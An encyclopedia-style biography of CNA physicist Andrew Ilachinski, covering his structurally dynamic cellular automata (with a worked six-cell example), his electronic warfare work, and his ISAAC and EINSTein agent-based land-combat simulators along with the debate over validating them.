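# Andrew Ilachinski: physicist and analyst of complexity, combat and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses

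## From theoretical physics to the Center for Naval Analyses

Andrew Ilachinski is a theoretical physicist who has worked since 1988 at CNA, a non-profit research organization in Arlington, Virginia, that includes the Center for Naval Analyses and advises the US Navy and Marine Corps. He works there in operations research, which uses mathematics, data and models to advise on military and other practical decisions. His career is interesting mainly for its continuity. As a doctoral student he studied how simple parts that react only to their neighbors can produce complicated patterns. He later modeled soldiers in a land battle as parts of this kind, and since 2017 he has written about military machines that choose their own courses of action and why ordinary testing cannot establish that they can be trusted.

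### Stony Brook and the study of complexity

Ilachinski earned bachelor's degrees in mathematics and physics and a doctorate in physics at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, according to an archived CNA biography. Metanexus' profile *Ilachinski, Andrew*, from about 2006, dates the doctorate to 1988. His thesis, *Computer Explorations of Self Organization in Discrete Complex Systems*, dealt partly with cellular automata whose grid changes along with its cells. *Structurally Dynamic Cellular Automata* (Ilachinski and Halpern, 1987) had already covered that subject. Paul Halpern earned a Stony Brook doctorate in 1987 under the physicist Max Dresden, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Paul Harold Halpern*. Neither Metanexus nor CNA's current biography names Ilachinski's adviser, so naming Dresden would be a guess.

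Four terms from this field recur throughout his work. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all update in steps by a rule that depends only on nearby cells. The wave that spectators make in a stadium is nearly one. Let each seat be a cell with three states: sitting (0), standing (1) and resting after having stood (2). At each step, a sitting spectator stands if a neighbor on either side is standing, a standing spectator sits down to rest, and a resting spectator returns to state 0. If the first person in a row of four stands up, the row passes through 1000, 2100, 0210 and 0021. The wave travels to the right even though each spectator responds only to the adjacent seats.

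The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* explains that, with suitable rules, cellular automata can emulate a universal Turing machine, an idealized general-purpose computer, and so compute anything computable.

Small changes in a rule can also have large effects. Take the resting state out of the stadium, so that people who have stood sit down and can stand again at once, and the row goes 1000, 0100, 1010, 0101. The wave still moves right, but the people behind it keep standing and sitting without end, which few would foresee from the wording of the rule. Emergent behavior is a pattern of the whole that appears in no rule for the parts and is hard to predict from those rules. Traffic jams are a less tidy example. On a crowded road one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and soon there is a jam with no accident at the front of it. The jam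 moves backward while every car in it is trying to go forward. The "self organization" in Ilachinski's thesis title is a closely related idea. In the lecture notes *Self-Organization and Emergent Complex Behavior*, the term covers the spontaneous formation of ordered structures from random starting conditions.

The spectators in the stadium never change their rule, whereas a complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that adjust to one another and to their surroundings. For example, commuters who lost twenty minutes on the bridge yesterday take the tunnel today, the tunnel fills up, and by the end of the week some of them are back on the bridge. Eidelson (1997), in *Complex Adaptive Systems in the Behavioral and Social Sciences*, counted individuals, groups and whole societies as systems of this type. Because the label covers so much, it explains little by itself, and any explanation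 has to come from the particular rules by which the parts adjust.

A modeler can try out such rules in an agent-based model by giving them to individual actors in a simulation and observing what the group does. To study supermarket queues, one could tell each simulated shopper to join the shortest line in sight and to switch if the next line moves faster, then close a checkout and see how waiting times change. An equation for the average wait would be quicker to solve, but it would leave out the switching. However, every result of the simulation depends on behavior that the modeler has written in, and a wrong guess about how shoppers behave can still produce a convincing simulated queue.

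### What CNA is and who pays for it

CNA describes itself as a nonprofit that works on national security, public health, homeland security, community safety and air traffic management. Its main customers are parts of the US government. One of its research divisions, Resources and Force Readiness, says it supports organizations including the offices of the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of the Navy, the Chief of Naval Operations and the Commandant of the Marine Corps, as well as fleet commands. Metanexus names the Marine Corps and the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's science funding agency, as sponsors of Ilachinski's studies of land warfare.

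*AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017) opens with a standard CNA notice that presents the document as "the best opinion of CNA at the time of issue" and not necessarily the opinion of the sponsor. CNA as an institution therefore stands behind the judgment as of that date, but the government office that paid for the study remains free to disagree, and the report is not a statement of Navy policy. The same notice appears at the front of his second report of that year, *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, and of a CNA (2021) report on the risks of autonomous systems, so it does not indicate a dispute over any particular finding. It does not prove independence either, because whoever commissions a study usually helps choose its question.

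CNA also does much of its work away from its offices. According to CNA's *Field Program*, the organization sends analysts for two to three years to posts such as aircraft carrier strike groups and Marine expeditionary forces, and keeps dozens of them in place at any time. These analysts, whom CNA has called field representatives, work beside the commander's staff and help with immediate problems. In a crisis or war, CNA sends more people, who also collect data and note questions for later study. The program belongs in part to CNA's *Operations Evaluation Group*, whose analysts attend nearly every major naval exercise, gather data there and afterwards piece together "reconstructions" of what each unit did and when.

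Most of that group's reports are classified or go only to the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. Ilachinski's operational work in his first years at CNA is therefore known publicly almost entirely from short biographies, two of which come from his employer. His textbooks and later reports are public, and outsiders have reviewed some of them.

### Whidbey Island and electronic warfare

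Ilachinski's own field posting was to the Navy's Tactical Electronic Warfare Wing at Whidbey Island, Washington. Metanexus reports that he gave technical support there for the EA-6B, an aircraft that jams enemy radar. A radar finds an aircraft by sending out pulses and detecting their echoes. A jammer transmits on the same frequency to hide the echo in noise or show the radar's operators false targets. To jam the right radar, the crew must first know which radars are switched on.

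In the early 1990s, at Whidbey Island, he first worked with what people now call AI. According to CNA's official biography, *Andrew Ilachinski, Ph.D*, he built a tool there that used neural networks to support the electronic warfare community. Metanexus lists what is probably the same or similar work as the application of neural nets to "electronic intelligence management and ambiguity resolution".

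A receiver measures a few properties of an incoming signal, such as its frequency, the length of each pulse and the interval between pulses. Two types of radar may overlap on all of these, even though one guides missiles and the other only helps ships navigate. A neural network can learn from examples to tell such radars apart. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by weights w₁, w₂, …, adds the products and an adjustable constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the sum, giving the output f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). In training, a program feeds the network signals from known radars and adjusts the weights and constants until the output matches the right label as often as possible. The network can then rank the candidates for an unlabeled signal.

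Neither biography gives the design, training data or error rate of Ilachinski's tool, so it is unclear how closely it followed this general scheme or whether it did better than looking a signal up in a table. CNA dates his work on AI from this project, which is fair as chronology because he was using neural networks some two decades before they came to dominate the field. But a program that sorts signals for a human crew is very different from the autonomous systems of his later reports, and the project is better evidence that he knew the technique early than that he had early views about military AI.

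He also observed and reconstructed Navy exercises, and he co-wrote the electronic warfare volume of CNA's report on Operation Desert Storm, the US-led campaign that drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991. In 1992 Commander William J. Luti complained in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* that the part electronic warfare had played in the success of the air campaign had "gone virtually unnoticed". Reconstruction is slow, empirical work, and Ilachinski had studied the records of a real campaign before he published his combat simulations, so his knowledge of war did not come from computer models alone.

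In another project from these years, Ilachinski applied simulated annealing, a search method that takes its name and mathematics from the slow cooling of metals, to surveillance of the sea surface. The biographies give no details of the problem he solved, but the method could be used, for example, to find good patrol routes for a handful of aircraft. The program starts with any plan, makes a small random change and keeps the change if the plan improves. If the plan gets worse by an amount Δ, the program keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. While T is high, the program accepts many changes for the worse, which helps it escape from plans that are only better than their immediate neighbors. As T falls, it accepts fewer of these changes and eventually settles on a plan.

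### From field analyst to principal research scientist

Cellular automata became central to his work again when the Marine Corps and the Office of Naval Research sponsored him to study land combat as a complex adaptive system. This work produced two simulations, ISAAC and EINSTein, and the book *Artificial War*. CNA credits him for it with having "pioneered" the use of agent-based modeling and evolutionary programming (methods that improve a solution by variation and selection) in military operations research. The claim comes from his employer and is vague, since "pioneered" could mean that he was the first to use these methods in the field or only that he was early and prominent. CNA also says he developed two of the earliest agent-based models of land warfare, a more modest claim that is easier to test because it depends on dates.

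Independent evidence is stronger for Ilachinski's command of cellular automata. Shalizi and Moore (2003), in *Cellular Automata*, a review for the London Mathematical Society, called his first textbook, *Cellular Automata: A Discrete Universe*, "the most comprehensive single-author book" on the subject to date. Both reviewers are specialists with no stake in CNA's reputation, though their review has no bearing on who first brought agents into military modeling. A notice of the same book in the journal *Kybernetes*, *Cellular Automata* (2003), also independently confirms that he was then working at the Center for Naval Analyses.

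CNA also lists research on radar modeling, swarms of people and of robots, terrorist networks, software for visualizing data as networks, tools for assessing risk, and the possible harm that sonar does to protected and endangered marine mammals. Swarms and terrorist networks fit the theme of local interaction. Radar modeling and the sonar work look more like a naval analyst's ordinary work on what the Navy needs studied, and not every project should be read as part of one theory. Ilachinski himself has described the continuity in his work in terms of his training. In *Upcoming "Worlds Within Worlds" Exhibit*, which announced an exhibition of the photographs he also publishes, Ilachinski (2009) wrote that he still used physics in his "day job" and could not help seeing the world as a physicist.

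According to CNA, he sits on the editorial boards of the *Journal of Cellular Automata* and the *International Journal of General Systems*, and has briefed JASON on complexity science. JASON is a group of scientists who advise the US government on technical questions of national security. Nature's *JASON past present and future* describes it as a body that chooses its own members' expertise, is under no obligation to please, and has lasted by balancing usefulness against independence. An invitation to brief JASON suggests that its members wanted to hear about the subject, but not that they endorsed what they heard. CNA does not date the briefing or say what came of it.

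Ilachinski was a Principal Research Scientist at CNA in January 2026, and there is no public sign that his title has changed since. CNA also lists him on the team of its Center for Autonomy and AI, which studies how the armed forces can adopt both technologies. His two 2017 reports covered the same subject, as did the podcast he co-hosted from 2017 until 2023.

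## Cellular automata whose connections change

In an ordinary cellular automaton, the cells' values change but each cell keeps the same neighbors. In a 1987 paper in *Complex Systems*, published while Ilachinski was still a doctoral student, he and Halpern let the neighbors change too. In their model, cells can affect one another only through links, which appear and disappear depending on the cells' values. They called it a structurally dynamic cellular automaton.

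### Values, links and three rules

The model has N cells, numbered 1 to N, and each holds a 0 or a 1. Its state at any step consists of a value vector σ, which lists the cells' values, and an N-by-N connectivity matrix λ, in which λᵢⱼ is 1 if cells i and j are linked and 0 if they are not. The distance between two cells is the number of links on the shortest path between them, so direct neighbors are at distance 1 and next-nearest neighbors are at distance 2. Alonso-Sanz and Adamatzky restate the model in these terms in *On Memory and Structural Dynamism in Excitable Cellular Automata with Defensive Inhibition* (2012).

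Three rules act at every step. The value rule sets each cell's new value from the cells currently linked to it, as in an ordinary cellular automaton. The coupler adds links between some pairs of next-nearest neighbors, and the decoupler removes links between some pairs of direct neighbors.

A link rule can also depend on the cells around a pair. Ilachinski distinguishes three classes of rules. The most detailed class, the "restricted totalistic" rules, uses three groups of cells: the pair itself, the cells linked to exactly one of the pair, and the cells linked to both. The program adds up the values in each group, and the rule specifies what happens to the link for every possible set of three sums.

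### An illustration with six cells

The following example is an illustration and does not come from the 1987 paper. Six cells in a ring hold the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Each cell takes the sum of its neighbors modulo 2, meaning that it becomes 1 if an odd number of its neighbors are 1 and otherwise becomes 0:

σᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ(t) σⱼ(t) mod 2

Next-nearest neighbors whose values are both 1 become linked, and direct neighbors whose values are both 1 lose their link. All updates use the values and links from before the step.

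| Step | Values on a fixed ring | Values with changing links | Links added | Links removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101000 | 101000 | | |
| 1 | 000101 | 000101 | 1–3 | |
| 2 | 101000 | 101000 | 4–6 | |
| 3 | 000101 | 101101 | | 1–3 |
| 4 | 101000 | 101000 | 1–3, 1–4, 3–6 | 3–4, 4–6, 6–1 |
| 5 | 000101 | 101101 | | 1–3 |
| 6 | 101000 | 101101 | 1–3, 4–6 | 1–4, 3–6 |
| 7 | 000101 | 101101 | | 1–3, 4–6 |
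| 8 | 101000 | 000000 | 1–3, 4–6 | |

On the fixed ring, the values alternate forever. With changing links, the values match those on the fixed ring for two steps, because the new link between cells 1 and 3 at first joins two 0s and adds nothing to either sum. At step 3, cells 1 and 3 are both 1 again, and because each now counts the other as a neighbor, both stay at 1 instead of dropping to 0. The values become 101101, which breaks the cycle, and the link between cells 1 and 3 disappears in the same step.

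By step 6 the ring has split into two triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6. They can never rejoin, because the coupler only connects cells that already share a neighbor. At step 8 every value is 0, and nothing changes after that because both link rules need a pair of 1s.

Six cells on a fixed ring have 2⁶ = 64 possible states. There are 15 possible links among six cells, so letting the links change raises the number of states to 2²¹, or about two million. Most of these states never occur in a given run, but the increase helps explain why it is hard to predict from the rules where such an automaton will end up.

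### Growth, decay and dimension

Ilachinski and Halpern defined the model formally, then ran it with various parameters and described its behavior qualitatively, according to *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021). Depending on its rules, such an automaton may gain links without limit, settle into a short cycle or decay. *Emergent Properties in Structurally Dynamic Disordered Cellular Networks* (Nowotny and Requardt, 2006) describes the square-grid examples in Ilachinski's later textbook and in Halpern's *A Guide to Structurally Dynamic Cellular Automata* (1989). In these examples, diagonal links appear and some of them later vanish, and some of the original horizontal and vertical links vanish and return.

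After enough of these changes a grid no longer looks like a grid, so Ilachinski and Halpern described its structure with an "effective dimension", the average number of next-nearest neighbors divided by the average number of direct neighbors. A cell on a square grid has four direct neighbors and eight at distance 2, which gives 8/4 = 2, the expected dimension for a flat surface. The six-cell ring starts at 2/2 = 1 and falls to 3/4 after step 2, when it has two extra links.

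A rough calculation can sometimes predict the outcome without a simulation. It treats every cell as a 1 with the same probability p and every pair as equally likely to be linked. Suppose the link rules of the six-cell example are applied to a large lattice with L pairs of direct neighbors and M pairs of next-nearest neighbors. Both cells in a pair are 1s with probability p², so the coupler adds about p²M links, the decoupler removes about p²L, and the net change is p²(M − L). Since M/L is the effective dimension, the lattice tends to gain links when its dimension is above 1 and lose them when it is below 1. The calculation assumes that values and links are random and unrelated, so it becomes unreliable once the rules have produced a pattern.

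In *Behavior of Topological Cellular Automata*, Halpern and Caltagirone (1990) tested whether the coupling between values and links matters. They gave the cells the same modulo 2 rule as in the example above, changed the links by simple Boolean (true-or-false) rules, and compared the results with lattices whose links changed at random. With the Boolean rules, stable structures of noninteger dimension emerged. They also varied the value rule, the starting lattice and the starting values, and saw self-organization, growth, decay and periodic behavior. The comparison with random changes is better evidence than the patterns alone, because it suggests that the rules, and not just rewiring, produced the stable structures. The noninteger dimension is less impressive than it sounds if, as seems likely, it came from the ratio of averages described above, since six cells and two extra links are enough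 to produce a value of 3/4.

### Space as part of the dynamics

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter curves spacetime and the curvature guides how matter moves. An ordinary cellular automaton has no counterpart to this because its grid is fixed. In a structurally dynamic one, distance is the number of links between cells, so a new link brings two regions closer together and a lost link can separate them permanently. If the values stand for matter and the links for geometry, each affects the other, and the rules have to produce space as well as the matter in it.

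Nowotny and Requardt started from this idea in the early 1990s, without knowing of the 1987 paper. They wanted a model of spacetime at the Planck scale, the extremely small scale at which physicists expect quantum effects to disrupt ordinary geometry. Requardt learned of the earlier work only years later, when he reviewed Ilachinski's textbook. The 1987 paper then gave them a related model to compare with their own.

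The two models differ in several ways. In Nowotny and Requardt's networks, a cell can hold any whole number of units, positive or negative, and each link has a direction. At each step one unit moves along every link, so the total never changes. In their first type of network, links join cells whose values differ greatly; in the second, links join cells whose values are close but not equal. Every cell starts with a link to every other cell, in loose imitation of the big bang, and any two cells can later link up again, however far apart they have become. In the typical examples from Ilachinski and Halpern, links form only between cells that were close together on the original grid. Their definition does allow links between cells that started farther apart, as in step 4 of the table above, which links cells 1 and 4 from opposite sides of the ring.

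The first type of network almost always fell into a cycle of six steps, whatever its size and starting state. The few exceptions had periods that were multiples of six, up to 36 steps in a network of 810 cells. Nowotny and Requardt could reproduce the six-step cycle by hand with two cells but could not explain why it persists in large networks. In the second type, the length of the cycles grew roughly exponentially with the number of cells. Nowotny and Requardt also found an abrupt change in 200-cell networks of the first type as they raised the difference in values needed for a link. The number of links at each cell stayed almost constant below a threshold of about 35 and fluctuated strongly above it.

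They also doubted the effective dimension, because it depends only on cells up to two links apart, while dimension ought to describe a network at large scale. In an endless tree where every cell has three neighbors, each cell has six next-nearest neighbors, so the ratio is 2, the same as for a flat grid. But the number of cells within r links roughly doubles each time r increases by one in the tree, whereas it grows only like r² on the grid. Nowotny and Requardt preferred to count the cells β(r) within r links and take the limit of ln β(r)/ln r as r grows. This limit is 2 for the grid but infinite for the tree. It requires an endless network, so a simulation of a few hundred cells can give only a rough indication of its value.

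All of these are mathematical models that have not been tested as physics. Nowotny and Requardt hoped that an ordered, smooth spacetime might emerge from a disordered network, but they did not report such a result or compare their model with physical measurements. They warned against "an overly optimistic attitude" and argued that imitating quantum effects numerically would not be enough, because the effects in the automaton would also need to have the same structure as quantum theory.

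### Uses in computer science

Majercik's master's thesis (1994) treated structurally dynamic cellular automata as models of computation rather than of nature. Majercik defined three new versions, proved that they are faster than conventional cellular automata, and described a structurally dynamic automaton that can simulate any conventional one. Ordinary cellular automata can already compute anything computable, so links that change do not make more problems solvable, but they can save time. In a line of cells that interact only with their direct neighbors, a signal moves at most one cell per step. Adding a link that skips a cell lets the signal move two cells in one step.

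*Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) dropped the cell values, leaving a network in which links change in response to other links. Ilachinski and Halpern had listed this as a possible extension. The paper includes a proof that the model always stabilizes for the family of rules it considers, whereas earlier work on a similar model without cell values relied on experiments.

Alonso-Sanz and Adamatzky added memory to an automaton of this kind, in which each cell is resting, excited or recovering. A link forms between excited next-nearest neighbors and disappears between recovering neighbors. In the version with memory, the rules act on the most frequent of the last three states of each cell and link. On a 45-by-45 grid with random starting values, the automaton without memory ended up with few active cells and an irregular mesh unlike the original grid. With memory, it kept more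 active cells and more links, and stayed closer to the original grid. Ten further runs from other random states gave similar results. Memory in the cells preserved the original pattern better than memory in the links.

Structurally dynamic cellular automata resemble a brain in that activity changes connections and connections channel activity. *A Computational Model of Learning and Memory Using Structurally Dynamic Cellular Automata* (2024) builds on this resemblance. It proposes that a small set of biologically plausible functions, such as detecting signals that coincide and applying rewards and penalties, is sufficient to set up a space of information in which computation can take place. The proposal is theoretical, and evidence that real brains work this way would have to come from neuroscience.

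### *Cellular Automata: A Discrete Universe*

Ilachinski covered structurally dynamic automata in his first textbook (World Scientific, 2001), which has about 800 pages and twelve chapters. It starts with the mathematics and the behavior of basic rules, then covers dynamical systems, formal languages, probabilistic automata, fluid flow, neural networks and artificial life, and ends with a chapter on fundamental physics. The notice in *Kybernetes* describes the book as accessible to students in the last two years of an undergraduate degree and meant for people in chaos research, computer science and applied mathematics. Shalizi and Moore thought its real audience was physicists, because it uses the notation of fluid dynamics without explaining it.

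The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy organizes its survey of cellular automata around four uses that Ilachinski lists near the start of the book: as computing engines, as simulators of discrete dynamical systems, as aids to thinking about patterns and complexity, and as original models of fundamental physics.

Nowotny and Requardt called Ilachinski's book "beautiful". *Kybernetes* mostly reprinted the publisher's description and added warm praise from Paul Halpern, without mentioning that Halpern had written the 1987 paper with Ilachinski. Shalizi and Moore's review is more useful because it goes through the book chapter by chapter. They admired the material on reversible automata, whose steps can be run backward, and the account of why some grids simulate fluids well. They objected that Ilachinski repeated the claim that automata must evolve toward the "edge of chaos", a zone between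 order and disorder, to compute. In their view, other researchers had refuted this claim in 1993. They found him too uncritical of a crude model of AIDS, wondered whether his model of land combat was realistic, and wrote that the chapter on neural networks "has nothing to do with the rest of the book".

Shalizi and Moore's harshest comments concern the last chapter, "Is Nature, Underneath It All, a CA?" It reviews the speculation that space, time and matter are discrete at the smallest scale and only appear continuous, as a newspaper photograph printed in dots appears smooth. Ilachinski presents cellular automata as possible forerunners of a new physics based on information. Shalizi and Moore accepted that serious physicists had entertained the idea, but called the chapter "a potpourri of speculative theories" that never examined whether any of them had led to progress. They would have preferred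 a few models worked through in rigorous detail. They also pointed out that an automaton meant to capture general relativity would need cell values that modify the lattice, a feature Ilachinski and Halpern had introduced in 1987.

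## Modeling land combat with simple agents

Ilachinski's work on land combat started as an argument against a pair of equations from the First World War. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, devised them to describe how two forces wear each other down by aimed fire. Let R and B be the numbers of red and blue fighters still in action, and let r and b be the rates at which one red fighter and one blue fighter put enemies out of action. Then:

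dR/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −rR

Each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives the "square law", in which R₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers:

r(R₀² − R²) = b(B₀² − B²)

If 100 red fighters face 80 equally effective blue ones, red has √(100² − 80²) = 60 left when the last blue fighter falls. Red has lost half as many fighters as blue, although it began with only a quarter more. For a draw, each blue fighter would have to be about 1.56 times as effective as a red one.

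*EINSTein Goes to War*, CNA's primer on ground combat models (Fredlake and Wang, 2008), points out that the equations assume that all members of a force have the same weapons and vulnerabilities, that everyone is within range of every enemy, and that lethality stays constant. Ilachinski had two main objections in *EINSTein*, a 2008 chapter on his own simulator. The equations don't include space, so a force's movements have no effect on its losses. They also leave out the individual soldier, who makes mistakes, differs from other soldiers and adapts as the battle changes.

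Historical evidence does not settle how well Lanchester's equations describe combat. Most records give only starting strengths and casualties, often for just one side. The battle of Iwo Jima fits the equations, but Ilachinski noted that it matched their assumptions unusually closely. An analysis of the Inchon–Seoul campaign in Korea was inconclusive. Other versions of the equations can represent reinforcements or an ambush. Fredlake and Wang mainly blamed the builders of later computer models, who often used Lanchester's mathematics where its assumptions do not hold.

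### The Marine Corps and the "new sciences"

According to Marinus in *Maneuverist No. 3*, Marine generals learned about complexity science in a series of workshops that began after September 1994, when the Commandant, General Carl Mundy, wanted to give his successor a head start on planning. The consultants included M. Mitchell Waldrop, who had written a popular book on complexity. In July 1995 the head of the Marine Corps Combat Development Command ordered a study of how nonlinear science, which deals with systems whose effects are out of proportion to their causes, could be applied to war. Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper, who took over the command that year, set up an Office of New Sciences and approached Ilachinski.

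The first result was *Land Warfare and Complexity* (1996), a mathematical sourcebook followed by an assessment of how far the theory applied to land war. The Marines were a receptive customer because their doctrine already favored giving junior leaders freedom to act. Marinus argues that the nonlinear sciences "strongly confirm" that doctrine. This agreement is also a reason for caution, since people tend to examine an analogy less closely when it supports what they already believe.

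Ilachinski (2004), in *Artificial War*, the book that sums up the project, sorts the possible applications into eight tiers:

| Tier | Application | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Metaphors for war | A shift to metaphors of complexity |
| II | Policy and strategy | Organizational structure, intelligence analysis |
| III | Conventional models | Generalized Lanchester equations |
| IV | Description of combat | Fractals, signs of chaos in historical data |
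| V | Combat technology | Image compression, cryptography |
| VI | Combat aids | Tank strategies evolved by computer |
| VII | Synthetic combat environments | Cellular automata, agent-based simulations |
| VIII | New conceptions of combat | Exploiting chaos, "fire-ant warfare" |

The tiers need different kinds of evidence. A metaphor only has to help an officer think, but the claim that casualty records show chaos is either true or false, so success in one tier lends little support to another. Ilachinski's simulators belong to the seventh tier.

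### Grid, ranges and personalities

ISAAC (Irreducible Semi-Autonomous Adaptive Combat) was an agent-based model that ran on DOS. In *A Concise User's Guide to ISAAC-FL*, Ilachinski (1997) called it a "toy model" meant to show that some features of land combat emerge from the interactions of individual combatants. Its successor for Windows, EINSTein (Enhanced ISAAC Neural Simulation Toolkit), is also agent-based and has terrain, more weapons and better tools for collecting data.

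The battlefield is a square grid with a red flag and a blue flag, usually in opposite corners. An agent stands for a soldier, a tank or another small unit, and typically tries to reach the enemy's flag. It has a movement range, a fire range and a sensor range, within which it detects other agents. With a movement range of 1, it can stay where it is or move to any of the eight squares around it.

At each step, every agent first fires at the enemies within its fire range, and each shot hits with a probability the user sets. A hit injures a healthy agent and kills an injured one, which then disappears from the grid. The surviving agents then move.

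Six weights, which Ilachinski calls a personality, determine an agent's move. There is one each for healthy friends, healthy enemies, injured friends, injured enemies, the agent's own flag and the enemy's flag. A positive weight draws the agent toward the item and a negative weight drives it away. The user can also give injured agents a different set of weights, for example to make them avoid enemies and seek friends.

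For each square it could move to, the agent calculates a penalty Z:

Z = (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + w₃D₃ + w₄D₄) / (√2 s) + w₅(F_new/F_old) + w₆(E_new/E_old)

Here D₁ to D₄ are the average distances from that square to the four groups of agents within sensor range, in the order given above, and s is the sensor range. F and E are the distances to the agent's own flag and the enemy's flag, measured from the new square and from the current one. The agent moves to the square with the lowest penalty, choosing at random among squares whose penalties are nearly equal. Later versions add terms for terrain, cover and other factors but keep this basic form.

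Suppose an agent is 10 squares from the enemy flag, with a single enemy 4 squares away on the direct line to it. The sensor range is 5, the flag weight is 10, and all weights except those for the flag and the enemy are zero. On that line the agent has three options:

| Move | Distance to flag | Distance to enemy | Z, enemy weight −3 | Z, enemy weight −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 9 | 3 | 9 − 1.27 = 7.73 | 9 − 4.24 = 4.76 |
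| Stay | 10 | 4 | 10 − 1.70 = 8.30 | 10 − 5.66 = 4.34 |
| Back | 11 | 5 | 11 − 2.12 = 8.88 | 11 − 7.07 = 3.93 |

The agent advances with an enemy weight of −3 and retreats with −10. The diagonal squares have slightly lower penalties (7.71 forward, 3.83 back), so the agent sidesteps a little as it advances or retreats.

Because the sensor range s is in the formula's denominator, a longer range makes every friend and enemy count for less relative to the flags. If the range rises from 5 to 8, the agent with the weight of −10 advances, even though the enemy is just as close and just as dangerous.

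### Thresholds and breeding

Three threshold rules can override the weights. An agent advances on the enemy flag only if it has a minimum number of friends nearby, and it stops seeking friends once it has enough of them. It engages the enemy only if the number of friends minus the number of enemies in the area reaches a set value. An agent with a combat threshold of 3 is cautious and fights only when it has at least three more friends than enemies, while one with a threshold of −4 fights even when enemies outnumber its friends by four.

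A stripped-down ISAAC agent has 25 parameters: twelve weights (six for each state of health), five ranges, six thresholds and two weapon settings. There are too many combinations to try them all, so EINSTein includes a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with a pool of random red forces, each coded as a string of up to 80 "genes", and keeps the blue force fixed. Each red force fights from several starting positions, and the program scores it on a mission such as reaching the blue flag quickly or losing few agents. The program then discards some of the weaker forces, combines the strings of the better ones, makes a few random changes and repeats the process.

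### Battles on the grid

Small changes to the settings can reshape a battle, even though the agents have no rules for forming lines or skirmishing. Fredlake and Wang put 300 agents on each side and gave both sides the same weights. With a sensor range of 10 and a movement range of 1, the forces stopped when they detected each other and formed two firing lines across the battlefield. When both ranges were 5, the forces ran into each other and broke up into small firefights all over the grid.

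EINSTein can also reproduce the results of Lanchester's equations. Ilachinski fixed 100 agents a side in place, let them all see one another and set the probability of a hit at 0.005. Average losses then rose in direct proportion to the hit probability, as the equations imply. In a scenario with maneuver, losses rose only with about the square root of the hit probability. M. K. Lauren of the New Zealand Defence Force, who used EINSTein and similar models, found something closer to a cube root. Under a cube-root rule, a force whose shots are one eighth as likely to kill still inflicts half the losses. Ilachinski suggested that a modern army on a peacekeeping mission could therefore badly underestimate a poorly armed militia. He made this conditional on the agents resembling real combat more closely than the equations do, which the simulations alone cannot establish.

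Ilachinski also tested whether better sensors always help. He set 100 red agents against 50 blue ones with the same weights, fire range of 4 and accuracy. Red was more aggressive. When both sides had a sensor range of 5, red broke through, though some of its agents left the main group to go after nearby enemies. At a range of 7, red massed almost its whole force at the blue flag and also protected its own. At 9, it did worse at both tasks. A wider sweep of sensor ranges and combat thresholds also showed that red's performance did not rise steadily with sensor range.

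Ilachinski attributed this to agents with too much information spreading their efforts too thinly. Another possible cause is the penalty formula. If the runs used it as printed, raising s from 5 to 9 nearly halved the influence of each square of distance to friends and enemies, so red's priorities changed along with its sensor range. A run with a longer sensor range but the same scale factor would separate the two effects.

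In one test of the genetic algorithm, Ilachinski gave 50 red agents 40 steps to get within 7 squares of a flag that 100 blue agents were defending. With ordinary settings, fewer than three red agents on average got that close. After the algorithm had run for 30 generations, with 75 candidate forces in each, almost 80 percent did. The winning force split in two, regrouped beyond the defenders' sensor range and attacked from two sides at once.

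He credited the success to the right mix of weights and thresholds, but the algorithm had also changed the agents' sensor and fire ranges. Both were 8 for healthy agents in the bred force, whereas the defenders and the original attackers had a sensor range of 5 and a fire range of 3. The search did produce the pincer movement, but the comparison cannot show how much of the success came from tactics rather than longer range.

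### Use by other researchers

According to Adamatzky's (2002) software review, *ISAAC*, the Marine Corps' Project Albert used ISAAC to study how maneuver, casualties and contact with the enemy are related. Adamatzky described the program as full of bugs and prone to crashing but "perfect as a 'proof-of-concept'". He also found it hard to tell whether the armed forces were actively using it, since they had published few results.

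The largest experiment with a public record is in Brown's (2000) *Agent based simulation as an exploratory tool*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis on the human side of combat. Brown built an urban and a desert scenario to study command and control, and completed about 750,000 runs on a personal computer and at a supercomputing center in Maui. To finish quickly with few losses, a simulated commander had to balance moving toward the objective against avoiding the enemy. Friction, the military term for the mishaps and delays that upset plans, could change the outcome considerably, but a strong bond between commander and subordinates reduced its effect. The large number of runs makes the averages precise for ISAAC, but it doesn't make them more accurate for real commanders.

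Brown's finding about experimental design is easier to rely on because it concerns only the simulator. A full factorial design tests every combination of settings, so ten settings with two values each require 1,024 combinations. Brown found that testing a well-chosen fraction of the combinations gave almost as much information.

By 2008 EINSTein had about 800 registered users, and Ilachinski listed studies that had used it to examine patrols, reconnaissance, riots, peacekeeping and the positioning of ships. New Zealand's defense researchers based their model, MANA, largely on his design. Ilachinski was also extending the approach to terrorist networks, and later proposed using such models to design and test robot swarms.

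### The dispute over validation

The main objection to this work is that producing plausible patterns does not make a toy model a valid model of war. Many different rules can produce a line of battle or a flanking move, and a program with dozens of adjustable settings will produce most patterns if someone tries enough combinations. The observer also supplies the military vocabulary. When red agents fall back, go around their pursuers and attack, it looks like a feint, but no agent planned to deceive anyone.

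Ilachinski replied that EINSTein is a tool for exploration. He wrote that agent-based combat models in general are "best used to enhance understanding, not as prediction engines". He considered validation "less of an issue" for an exploratory program than for one that claims to be realistic. He thought such a program would remain useful as long as its results were intuitive and its inputs were easy to carry over to more realistic models. But he accepted that any successful combat model must at some point be compared with experience.

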